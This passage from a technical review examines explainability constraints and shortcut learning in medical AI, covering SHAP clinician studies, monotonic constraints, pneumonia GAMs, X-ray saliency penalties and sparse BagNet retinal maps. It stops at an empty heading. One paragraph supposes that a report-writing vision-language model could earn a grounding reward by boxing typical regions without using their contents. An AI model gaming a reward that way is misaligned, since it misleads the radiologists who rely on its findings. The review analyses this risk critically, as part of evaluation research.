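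Six clinicians each compared the constrained and unconstrained models for 36 patients, 216 patients in all. For each patient, they saw two bar charts side by side, in random order. The charts came from SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature. Each chart showed the model's five most important features, the patient's values for them, and how far each feature raised or lowered predicted survival. The clinicians first watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the charts. They then chose the better prediction, without being told how the models differed, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

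The researchers designed the experiment to bring out differences between the two kinds of model. They trained the models on only 400 men because at that size the two kinds are about equally accurate but behave less alike than they do with more data. They picked nine pairs of models with especially large differences in their SHAP values, and drew half of the patients from those for whom the two models differed most.

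Even so, the clinicians chose the constrained model for only 103 of 216 patients (47.7%, 95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 whichever model they chose.

This figure is in an appendix. In the main text, the researchers emphasise that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values were further apart. With the differences summed over all features, each extra unit multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.34 (p = 0.031). If a clinician has a 48% chance of choosing it for an average patient, one extra unit would raise the chance to about 55%. The researchers regard this as first evidence that clinicians can tell which model agrees better with clinical experience.

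The evidence is weak. By the same arithmetic, the chance would be about 40% for a patient one unit below the average, so clinicians would have leaned towards the unconstrained model when the two models were more alike. If they had been unable to see a difference, the figure should have been near 50%. The regression also doesn't account for differences between individual clinicians, although each gave 36 of the answers and may have had particular habits. Developers who trained a model on these choices would have rewarded the unconstrained version slightly more often.

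The charts may partly explain this. A monotonic constraint governs how a prediction changes with stage, which a chart for one patient at one stage can't show. Each chart also shows only five features, so the clinicians may have been unable to see much of the measured distance. SHAP values can also conflict with a constraint that the model satisfies. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, constrained an XGBoost model for bladder cancer in much the same way, and 10.8% of its SHAP values for age still conflicted with the constraint.

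An older experiment with models that people could read had a more favourable result. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001) ran a rule-learning program with and without monotonic constraints on two problems, including screening for dementia. The constrained rules were at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The result may differ from that of the prostate cancer experiment because anyone who reads a written rule can see which way a finding affects the result.

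Both experiments measured preference, which is closer to trust than to reliance. The clinicians didn't use either model to help make decisions about patients.

### What additive models reveal

A constraint corrects only the features that somebody thought to list. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an unexpected problem with one feature. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

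The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent patients who had both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied such patients the care that had kept earlier ones alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar problems the networks contained, so they used logistic regression instead.

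Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on 9,847 pneumonia patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of features

Each f is a curve learned from the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. The curves can take almost any shape, whereas ordinary logistic regression allows only straight lines. A patient with an average risk of 10% has log odds of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, which raises the log odds to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. The model had 46 single features and ten pairs, which makes 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data readability did not reduce performance.

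The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had missed. But someone has to read the graphs to find such patterns, and the team's second model, for hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms. The team illustrated it with the top six terms for each of three patients.

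Clinicians may also find detailed curves hard to use. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) grew out of a study in which 12 stroke clinicians tried an earlier set of prediction models with SHAP explanations. Eight of them said that exact values for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose reduced their understanding. Small changes to a value visibly changed its contribution, which the clinicians considered meaningless because they think in the ranges that guidelines use. The researchers then retrained the models with those ranges as categories. Using categories can reduce accuracy somewhat. When Caruana and colleagues gave their pneumonia model categories chosen by medical experts, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

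The stroke clinicians wanted a model that matched their own reasoning. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a similar result from a study with 112 clinicians and developers, in which the developers stressed interpretability and the clinicians looked for clinical plausibility. A plausible model can still be wrong, and clinicians who judge a model by its plausibility won't notice a mistake they would also make.

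### Removing an artefact or erasing a finding

Whether a constraint improves a model depends on why the model's predictions differed from clinicians' judgment. In the bladder cancer study, they differed for two reasons. Abbas and colleagues used data from 435 patients in a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return. They tested each model by making one of a patient's features worse, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

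Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as doctors expect. But when the researchers increased the number of tumours entered into the unconstrained model, it predicted a lower risk in 19.7% of tests. Those predictions contradicted the pattern in the model's own data, and the constraint removed the error.

Tumour stage was different. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, the least advanced, but in only 28.4% of those at the more advanced stage T1. The unconstrained model had mostly learned this pattern from the data, and it lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of tests when the researchers raised the stage. The pattern probably arose because doctors treated advanced cancers more intensively, but the team had no suitable measure of treatment to test this. The AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, and calibration also looked normal, so the usual checks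 did not reveal the problem.

With the constraint, the model almost stopped using stage, which fell to 17th of the 18 features in importance. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" such features, which they consider correct. Ignoring stage is safer than reversing its effect, but it may still be wrong. If intensive treatment made advanced cancer look less dangerous in the data, the risk without that treatment is higher, and a model that ignores stage will underestimate it. The model also recovered its accuracy by using the 11 unconstrained features, some of which could reflect the same treatment decisions.

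The asthma case has the same difficulty. A constraint would have removed the apparent benefit of asthma, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs to know the risk without intensive care. The records can't show this risk if nearly all such patients received that care, and Caruana (2017) points out that withholding care to collect the data would be unethical. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

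Accuracy on held-back patients therefore can't settle the matter. These patients received the same care as the ones in the training data, so a model scores better on them if it has learned the effects of that care. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes earlier research in which people checked machine-learned rules for ones that made no medical sense. Their corrections didn't improve predictions on the original test set, but they did on a different sample of patients.

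Clinicians can also be too quick to call a surprising result an artefact. *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection* (Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 American patients. Those with asthma needed mechanical ventilation less often (13% against 23%) and were less likely to die. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* reviews evidence that patients with asthma were no less ill on arrival, and that steroids taken before admission contributed to their better outcomes. If something similar holds for pneumonia, part of the asthma effect predates hospital treatment, and deleting the asthma term would discard real information. That is uncertain, because these were influenza patients already in hospital, and *Mendelian randomization analysis reveals causal relationship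 between allergic diseases and influenza* describes asthma's effect on influenza severity as still under debate.

One of the nine constraints in Vallon's prostate cancer model may conflict with a true finding. The model can never give a man with a PSA of 3 a worse prediction than an otherwise identical man with a PSA of 6, however abnormal his cancer cells look. Kang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Survival outcomes of low prostate-specific antigen levels and T stages*, analysed 33,231 men with high-grade prostate cancer that had not spread. Men with a PSA below 4 died of prostate cancer at a 30% higher rate than similar men matched to them with a PSA between 4 and 10 (confidence interval 8% to 56%). Earlier studies had found the same pattern, and one hypothesis is that these low-PSA cancers have lost many features of normal prostate tissue and are especially aggressive.

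Kang and colleagues counted only deaths from prostate cancer, while Vallon's team counted deaths from any cause, so the PSA constraint may still be right for Vallon's model. If it is wrong, the overall AUC would hardly change, because men with a low PSA made up only 7% of Kang's high-grade patients, and most men with prostate cancer don't have high-grade disease. Kang's team also found worse survival at stage T1 than at T2, but they suspect that doctors recorded many stages inaccurately. If so, a constraint on stage would correct for errors in the records. To tell a mistaken constraint from one that corrects for bad records, developers would need to compare both models' predictions with actual survival among men with high-grade cancer, and to ask clinicians for exceptions as well as rules.

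## Chest X-ray classifiers penalised for using the wrong evidence

Radiologists know where the signs of pneumonia should be on a chest X-ray, and several research groups have used this knowledge to train neural networks with a penalty for relying on other parts of the image. A monotonic constraint, which works on inputs such as tumour stage where doctors know which direction is worse, doesn't suit these classifiers. Their inputs are pixels, and no radiologist can say whether a brighter pixel near the top of the image should raise the risk of pneumonia.

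These penalties are meant to stop networks from recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how easily this happens, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the team pooled the two collections, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone therefore had an AUC of 0.861.

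A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so part of its high score came from telling the hospitals apart. The researchers checked this by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying how many had pneumonia. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana University, which the network had never seen. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

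Zech's team also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it got only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH wrong. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, the network identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 squares on average. This may overstate how widely the clues were spread, because the network's result for each square also depends on the surrounding image. Still, differences between scanners or in image compression could leave traces almost anywhere, including in the lungs.

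Such differences also exist within a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. The problem recurred with COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

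### Penalising forbidden pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the penalty that later researchers adapted. Someone first marks the pixels in each training image that should be irrelevant. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × sum of (input gradient)² over the marked pixels

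A pixel's input gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as the pixel gets brighter. The output here is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each class.

Suppose a model has only two inputs, an opacity in the lung and a metal token in the corner. Each has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The model is a logistic regression that converts their weighted sum into a probability of pneumonia, p. The token's input gradient is then (1 − 2p) × the token's weight. The table compares two versions of the model on a patient who has pneumonia, an opacity and a token:

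| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of opacity | 1 | 3 |
| Weight of token | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Prediction loss | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| Squared gradient of token | 8.36 | 0 |
| Total when λ = 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Without the penalty, training favours version A because its prediction loss is lower. With λ at 0.01, training favours version B. For a healthy patient from a hospital that also uses the token, version A predicts an 88% risk of pneumonia and version B predicts 5%.

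Ross and colleagues used logarithms because they worked best in practice, and the example suggests why. Version A's prediction is so confident that a slight change in the token would hardly alter the probability, and the squared gradient of the probability itself would be only 0.003. Logarithms keep the penalty large for confident predictions. However, at a probability of exactly 50% the terms for the two classes cancel, so the penalty disappears even though the token could tip the prediction either way.

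The team could instead have required large gradients in the relevant pixels, but nobody knows how large those gradients should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because people may mark the wrong ones.

λ is harder to choose than most settings. Developers usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-back data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this will favour a model like version A. The researchers recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but one that was far too large reduced the model to guessing.

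One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on these. Penalising the network for using the squares restored its ordinary accuracy. The shortcut was small, and the researchers knew where it was because they had added it. None of their tests used X-rays.

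Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised the contribution of a whole group of pixels instead of each pixel's gradient. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits the signal in every layer into the part that comes from the chosen pixels and the rest. It uses less memory and computation than the gradient penalty, but *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that it needs special rules for each type of layer, which can exclude some network designs.

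Rieger's team tested the new penalty on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the cancers did. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for ordinary training, 0.89 with the new penalty and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. The team could not tune the gradient penalty properly because of memory limits. Leaving the images with patches out of training gave an AUC of 0.88. Other researchers have since trained a melanoma classifier using an attention loss based on dermatologists' markings.

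### Constraints that adjust their own weights

Developers have to fix λ before training with either penalty, but not with the augmented Lagrangian method of Shahbazian and colleagues. That method writes each requirement as g(θ) ≤ 0, where θ is the model's parameters and g measures how far the model falls short of the requirement.

The team first applied the method to a dataset of 768 people, some with diabetes. Of those with a glucose level above 170, 84% had diabetes, and one requirement was that the model should not predict a much lower probability of diabetes for these patients. A simple version of g would be 0.84 minus the average predicted probability in this group. If the average is 0.69, g is 0.15 and the model violates the requirement.

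Training minimises the augmented Lagrangian

prediction loss + Σ λᵢgᵢ + (μ/2) × Σ max(0, gᵢ)²

where each requirement has its own weight λᵢ, which starts at zero, and μ is a weight that they all share. After each round, the algorithm raises every λᵢ by μ × max(0, gᵢ). Suppose μ is 1 and the glucose requirement stays violated by 0.15. In the first round, the violation adds 0.5 × 0.15², or 0.011, to the total. Its λ then rises to 0.15 and the cost to 0.034, and a round later they reach 0.30 and 0.056. The algorithm also increases μ while the violations together exceed a set tolerance. A persistent violation therefore becomes more and more expensive, while a requirement that the model has never violated keeps a λ of zero and adds nothing.

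Developers still have to choose the tolerance, the starting value of μ and how fast it grows. The algorithm also revises the constraints as the model changes. The team's suggested formula for this adds a gradient, which has one entry for every parameter, to g, a single number, so it is unclear which constraints the finished model had to satisfy.

### The diabetes experiment

The requirements in the diabetes experiment were about predicted probabilities for patients whose measurements fell in particular ranges, and none involved an explanation. The team also mentions expert knowledge, but the targets were frequencies in the dataset. One target was a 100% chance of diabetes for anyone with a skin thickness of 60 or more, which suggests that very few patients were in that range.

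With all the constraints, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.6%. These figures fit a test set of 154 patients, a fifth of the data, in which case the constrained model got six more patients right. Shahbazian's team then compared the average size of each feature's SHAP values in the two models:

| Feature | Without constraints | With all constraints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.173 | 0.204 | +17.5% |
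| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.118 | 0.106 | −10.3% |
| Family-history score | 0.048 | 0.044 | −8.8% |
| Pregnancies | 0.038 | 0.042 | +9.6% |
| Blood pressure | 0.034 | 0.041 | +21.3% |
| Insulin | 0.025 | 0.054 | +114.8% |
| Skin thickness | 0.014 | 0.030 | +113.4% |

The team reports an average rise in importance of 36.8% and concludes that the method aligns the model's explanations with domain knowledge. The average depends heavily on insulin and skin thickness, which had been the least important features; for the other five, it is 5.9%.

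Training that ties predictions to ranges of a feature will tend to make them depend more on that feature, which raises its SHAP importance. A rise therefore shows little more than that the constraint had some effect. It doesn't show better alignment, because no clinician had specified how important insulin or skin thickness should be.

The results are inconsistent even as such a check. When the team constrained only blood pressure, the importance of blood pressure fell by 7.7%. When they constrained only BMI, the importance of BMI roughly doubled, but the importance of the family-history score more than tripled. One possible reason is that SHAP values add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. If a constraint pushes predictions towards extreme targets, every feature can gain importance at once without the model using better evidence.

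### The X-ray experiments

Shahbazian's team trained a small network on 2,000 X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, and also to predict the patient's gender and draw a box around the diseased area.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| AUC | 0.888 | 0.847 |
| Equalised odds difference (0 is best) | 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Equalised odds ratio (1 is best) | 0.514 | 0.648 |

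Equalised odds is a fairness measure that compares how often the model detects pneumonia in men and in women, and how often it gives each group false alarms. The 13% improvement that the team emphasises is a rise of 0.134 in the ratio between the groups, but the difference between them more than tripled and the AUC fell. The ratio and the difference can move in opposite directions because, when both rates are low, even a small difference can produce a low ratio. If 2% of healthy men and 1% of healthy women get false alarms, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. If the rates rise to 9% and 6%, the ratio improves to 0.67 but the difference grows to three points.

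Neither measure can show whether the network used the right part of the image, and neither can the boxes. The box and the diagnosis are separate outputs that share the network's earlier layers, so the diagnosis doesn't have to depend on what is inside the box. In two of the three examples the team prints, the predicted box roughly matches the true one but the diagnosis is wrong. In the third, the box lies only partly within the lung but the diagnosis is right. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that a well-placed box and a correct diagnosis don't always go together.

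The researchers also compared Grad-CAM maps by eye in a few examples and judged that the constrained network's maps were more concentrated on relevant regions. They did not report how much the maps overlapped with the diseased areas.

In a third experiment, they trained a network to recognise 14 chest conditions and required it to use similar evidence for men and women. The equalised odds difference shrank for eight conditions, grew for four and stayed the same for two. It grew for pneumonia, although the team lists pneumonia among the improvements.

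Shahbazian and colleagues report no evaluation by clinicians in any of the three experiments, so the results don't measure trust or reliance. They acknowledge that clinicians would have to write the constraints, which could be slow and error-prone.

### Better heat maps without better models

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence against the assumption behind these penalties, that a network whose saliency map covers the right region will also do better in new hospitals. They had started from that assumption themselves.

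They built two tests in which a shortcut present in the training X-rays was reversed in the test X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. The training X-rays came from two collections, and 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one of them. In the test X-rays, 90% came from the other. The second test, on pneumonia, used the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) as the shortcut in the same way. For the heart, the permitted region was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the team had seen differences between hospitals. For pneumonia, it was the area inside boxes that experts had drawn around the disease.

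The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. The first was the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The second, GradMask, is a variant that penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. The third trained the network only on images with the pixels outside the permitted region shuffled. The fourth, ActDiff, uses each image in both its normal and shuffled forms and penalises any difference between the network's internal signals for the two. The fifth, an adversarial method, is also meant to reduce that difference, but it trains a second network to tell the two forms apart.

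To score a map, the team took its most highlighted pixels, as many as the permitted region contains. They divided the area that these pixels share with the region by the total area that the two cover. This overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
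| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, which means that the ordinary network had relied on the direction of the beam and the reversal inverted its ranking. ActDiff corrected much of this, but its maps overlapped less with the disease than the ordinary network's. GradMask's maps overlapped more, but its predictions were no better than chance. In the heart test, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap. The network trained only on shuffled images had the highest AUC, but much lower overlap than those two. The input-gradient penalty did not help in either test, and its AUC in the heart test was well below that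 of ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which the network had to count crosses and a small box in the corner indicated the answer. On this dataset, runs with more overlap also had a higher AUC, but they found no such relationship across the runs on real X-rays. The penalties seem to work as intended when the shortcut is a visible object in one place, like the grey square beside the digits.

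Zech's hospital clues suggest why. If a scanner leaves traces in the lungs as well as in the corners of the image, a network can use only the lungs and still recognise the hospital. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes this problem in COVID-19 classifiers, which still learned to use differences between the data sources after the researchers cropped the X-rays to the lungs and removed several other known clues. Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies here, because when a map highlights the lungs, the network could be using an opacity or the texture that a particular scanner produces.

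Some methods also lowered performance when there was no shortcut to remove. With equal shares of patients from both collections, ActDiff reduced the average AUC for the enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63, though results varied greatly between runs. With the beam direction balanced, it reduced the average AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60. GradMask and the input-gradient penalty left performance almost unchanged in these conditions.

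The experiments were small, with 5,542 training X-rays for the heart and 2,696 for pneumonia, and a shortcut rarely reverses completely between real hospitals. The overlap for pneumonia was so low for every method that a relationship with AUC would have been hard to detect. However, the researchers tuned the methods on validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed, so the tuning could favour settings that avoided it. The input-gradient penalty performed poorly even with this advantage, which developers normally lack.

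A more recent method has had better results. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, penalised heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and gives each pixel a share of it. On COVID-19 X-rays from sources outside the training data, their networks outperformed several leading alternatives. This is compatible with the finding by Viviano's team that some penalties improved performance when the shortcut changed. Because map and model can disagree, a better-looking map is not enough to show that a penalty has worked, and developers need to test the model on X-rays from other hospitals.

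Correcting a map through training could even put clinicians at a disadvantage. A highlight on the patient's shoulder gives a radiologist a reason to doubt the prediction. If a penalty moves the highlight into the lungs but the network still relies on traces of the scanner in that region, the radiologist loses that warning, and clinicians already often fail to notice shortcuts.

### Maps that change during fine-tuning

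A map that looks right can also change when developers train the network further. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, took three kinds of network that had already learned from ordinary photographs and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They compared each network's maps after training only its final layers and again after fine-tuning deeper layers as well.

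The networks improved in the meantime, with AUCs rising from about 0.97 to above 0.99. To avoid confusing a changed explanation with a corrected mistake, the researchers looked only at the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both points. They measured how far the earlier and later maps overlapped, using two methods of drawing them:

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
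|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The maps changed considerably even though the diagnoses stayed right. InceptionV3 looked most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with one method and 0.40 with the other. Some of the change may have been an improvement, because a network that becomes more accurate may also use better evidence.

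None of these networks had an explainability constraint, so the study can't show whether one would have kept the maps stable. It still gives developers of constrained networks two reasons for caution. Developers who penalise Grad-CAM maps and then check the result with Grad-CAM may get a better score than another method would give. And if a hospital later fine-tunes the network on its own X-rays without the penalty, the network may stop meeting the constraint while its accuracy looks normal. Elangovan and Ting recommend that developers test claims about explanations with several methods and tell regulators which ones they used.

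### Rewards for pointing to the right region

Vision-language models, which can draft a report from an X-ray, can have a different form of the same problem. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's reports and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. Part of the score can be a grounding reward, which is higher when the model links each finding to the right region of the image. For example, the model might write "opacity in the left lower lung" and draw a box around it, and the reward would increase with the overlap between that box and a radiologist's.

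Viviano's objection applies to this reward in principle. The model could infer from the scanner that the patient probably has pneumonia, write that there is an opacity, and then draw a box where opacities usually are. It would earn much of the reward without basing the finding on the contents of the box. Shahbazian's pneumonia network had the same weakness, because its box and diagnosis were separate outputs. However, Viviano's team tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how often a report-writing model would do this.

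One advantage of a box over a saliency map is that it gives the finding a specific location, which a radiologist can check. If the model draws the box around healthy lung, she can see the mistake. If the box contains an opacity, she knows the finding is there, whether or not the model used it. But she can't infer that the model will be right about the next patient. To test that, developers could cover the boxed region and see whether the finding disappears from the report, then cover other regions and see whether it stays. A model that relied on a scanner's trace inside the box would pass both tests, so developers would also need to compare its errors on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

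## Sparse evidence maps for early diabetic retinopathy

A saliency map is calculated separately from a network's prediction, so it can highlight the right part of an image even when the prediction depends on something else. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a network that makes its prediction from the map itself. It scores every small patch of an image to form the map, then averages the scores to make the prediction. The team also tested whether the map helped ophthalmologists.

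The network detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small blood vessels caused by diabetes. Doctors photograph the back of the eye and grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative, the most advanced). The first signs are small bleeds and microaneurysms, which are bulges in tiny vessels that look like red dots. Most AI systems detect moderate disease (grade 2) or worse. Djoumessi's team chose the harder task of detecting any retinopathy, including mild disease (grade 1), which usually causes no symptoms.

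### How patch scores become a prediction

The design builds on BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) developed for ordinary photographs in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, in which each feature can draw on only a small patch of the image. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, its top five predictions included the correct label for 87.6% of images.

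A retinal photograph of 512 × 512 pixels contains about 3,600 such patches, each shifted eight pixels from the last. The original BagNet computes 2,048 features for every patch, averages each feature over the whole image, and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, swapped the last two steps. Both steps only add and multiply by fixed numbers, so the result is the same, but weighting first gives each patch its own score:

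score for the image = (sum of patch scores) / (number of patches)

The network does this for "disease" and for "healthy" and converts the two results into probabilities. Only the difference between them matters, so they can be treated as a single map in which positive scores count towards disease. The 2023 team also added a sparsity penalty, which makes the network a sparse BagNet. Training minimises

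prediction loss + λ × (sum of the absolute patch scores)

Here are two possible maps of the same diseased eye, simplified to nine patches:

| Without penalty | | | With penalty | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | −3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Both sets of scores add up to 18, so the average is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of retinopathy. Suppose an ophthalmologist recognises the bottom right patch as dust on the lens. In the second map, she can replace that patch's score of 6 with zero, which lowers the average to 1.33 and the probability to 79%. She could do the same calculation with the first map, because BagNet's map is faithful with or without the penalty, but she would have nine scores to judge, some of which cancel out.

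In the real network, the patches overlap, so one speck of dust affects about 16 scores. She also can't see how the network got each score from the pixels.

### What λ trades away

The absolute scores add up to 36 in the first map and 18 in the second, so at equal prediction loss the second has the lower total loss for any positive λ. The penalty removes scores that cancel out, and scores for features that are almost as common in healthy eyes as in diseased ones, because these reduce the prediction loss by less than they add to the penalty. It doesn't directly favour concentrated evidence, since nine patches with a score of 2 each would also add up to 18.

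The penalty also weakens real evidence. In the example, raising a lesion's score by one raises the average by 1/9. This lowers the prediction loss by about (1 − p)/9, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer, but raises the penalty by λ. Training on this photograph alone would therefore stop when p reaches 1 − 9λ, which is 91% for a λ of 0.01 and 73% for a λ of 0.03. If λ is above 0.056, the lesion's score stays at zero and the probability stays at 50%. A large λ gives a clean map but can make the network miss faint lesions.

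The 2023 team chose by hand the largest λ that did not reduce performance too much on held-back images. They suggest that a manufacturer could instead set a minimum performance level and use the largest λ that meets it.

### The cost in accuracy

The 2023 study separates the cost of small patches from the cost of the penalty. Its task was to detect moderate or worse disease, and an ophthalmologist marked the lesions in 15 test images:

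| Network | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive patches that contained a marked lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.960 | 81.0% | not measured |
| BagNet without penalty | 0.957 | 77.9% | 21.9% |
| Sparse BagNet | 0.937 | 75.0% | 79.1% |

Restricting the network to small patches lowered AUC by 0.003, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 0.020, but the share of highlighted patches that contained a lesion rose from about a fifth to about four fifths.

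In their 2025 study, Djoumessi and colleagues trained a sparse BagNet and a ResNet-50 to detect any retinopathy and tested both on 6,956 images from the same American source. They call the models' performance comparable, which is fair for accuracy (90.6% for the sparse BagNet and 91.4% for the ResNet). But 74% of the test images were healthy, so a model that called every eye healthy would have been 74% accurate. The ResNet had a higher AUC, at 0.935 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.943) against 0.904 (0.894 to 0.913), and higher sensitivity, at 76.5% against 70.9%. The confidence intervals don't overlap on either measure. Of the 1,838 images with retinopathy, the sparse BagNet missed about 535 and the ResNet about 432. The sparse BagNet gave about 50 fewer false alarms among the 5,118 healthy images.

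The team then tested both networks on ten other collections without retraining them. The ResNet had the higher AUC on six and the sparse BagNet on four. On the largest, 12,513 images from China, the sparse BagNet found 66.9% of the cases and the ResNet 80.0%. On 3,662 images from India, the sparse BagNet had an AUC of 0.995 and the ResNet 0.972. The constraint's effect on performance therefore depends on where the images come from, and a hospital would have to measure it on its own patients.

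A later method may avoid the loss of accuracy. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) adds the same kind of evidence map to ordinary networks, without limiting patch size. On retinal photographs from the same source, a ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.923 both in its standard form and with a sparse map. However, the map locates evidence less precisely. Each score can draw on a large area of the photograph, so a high score in one place doesn't guarantee that the evidence is there.

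### Whether the highlighted patches contain lesions

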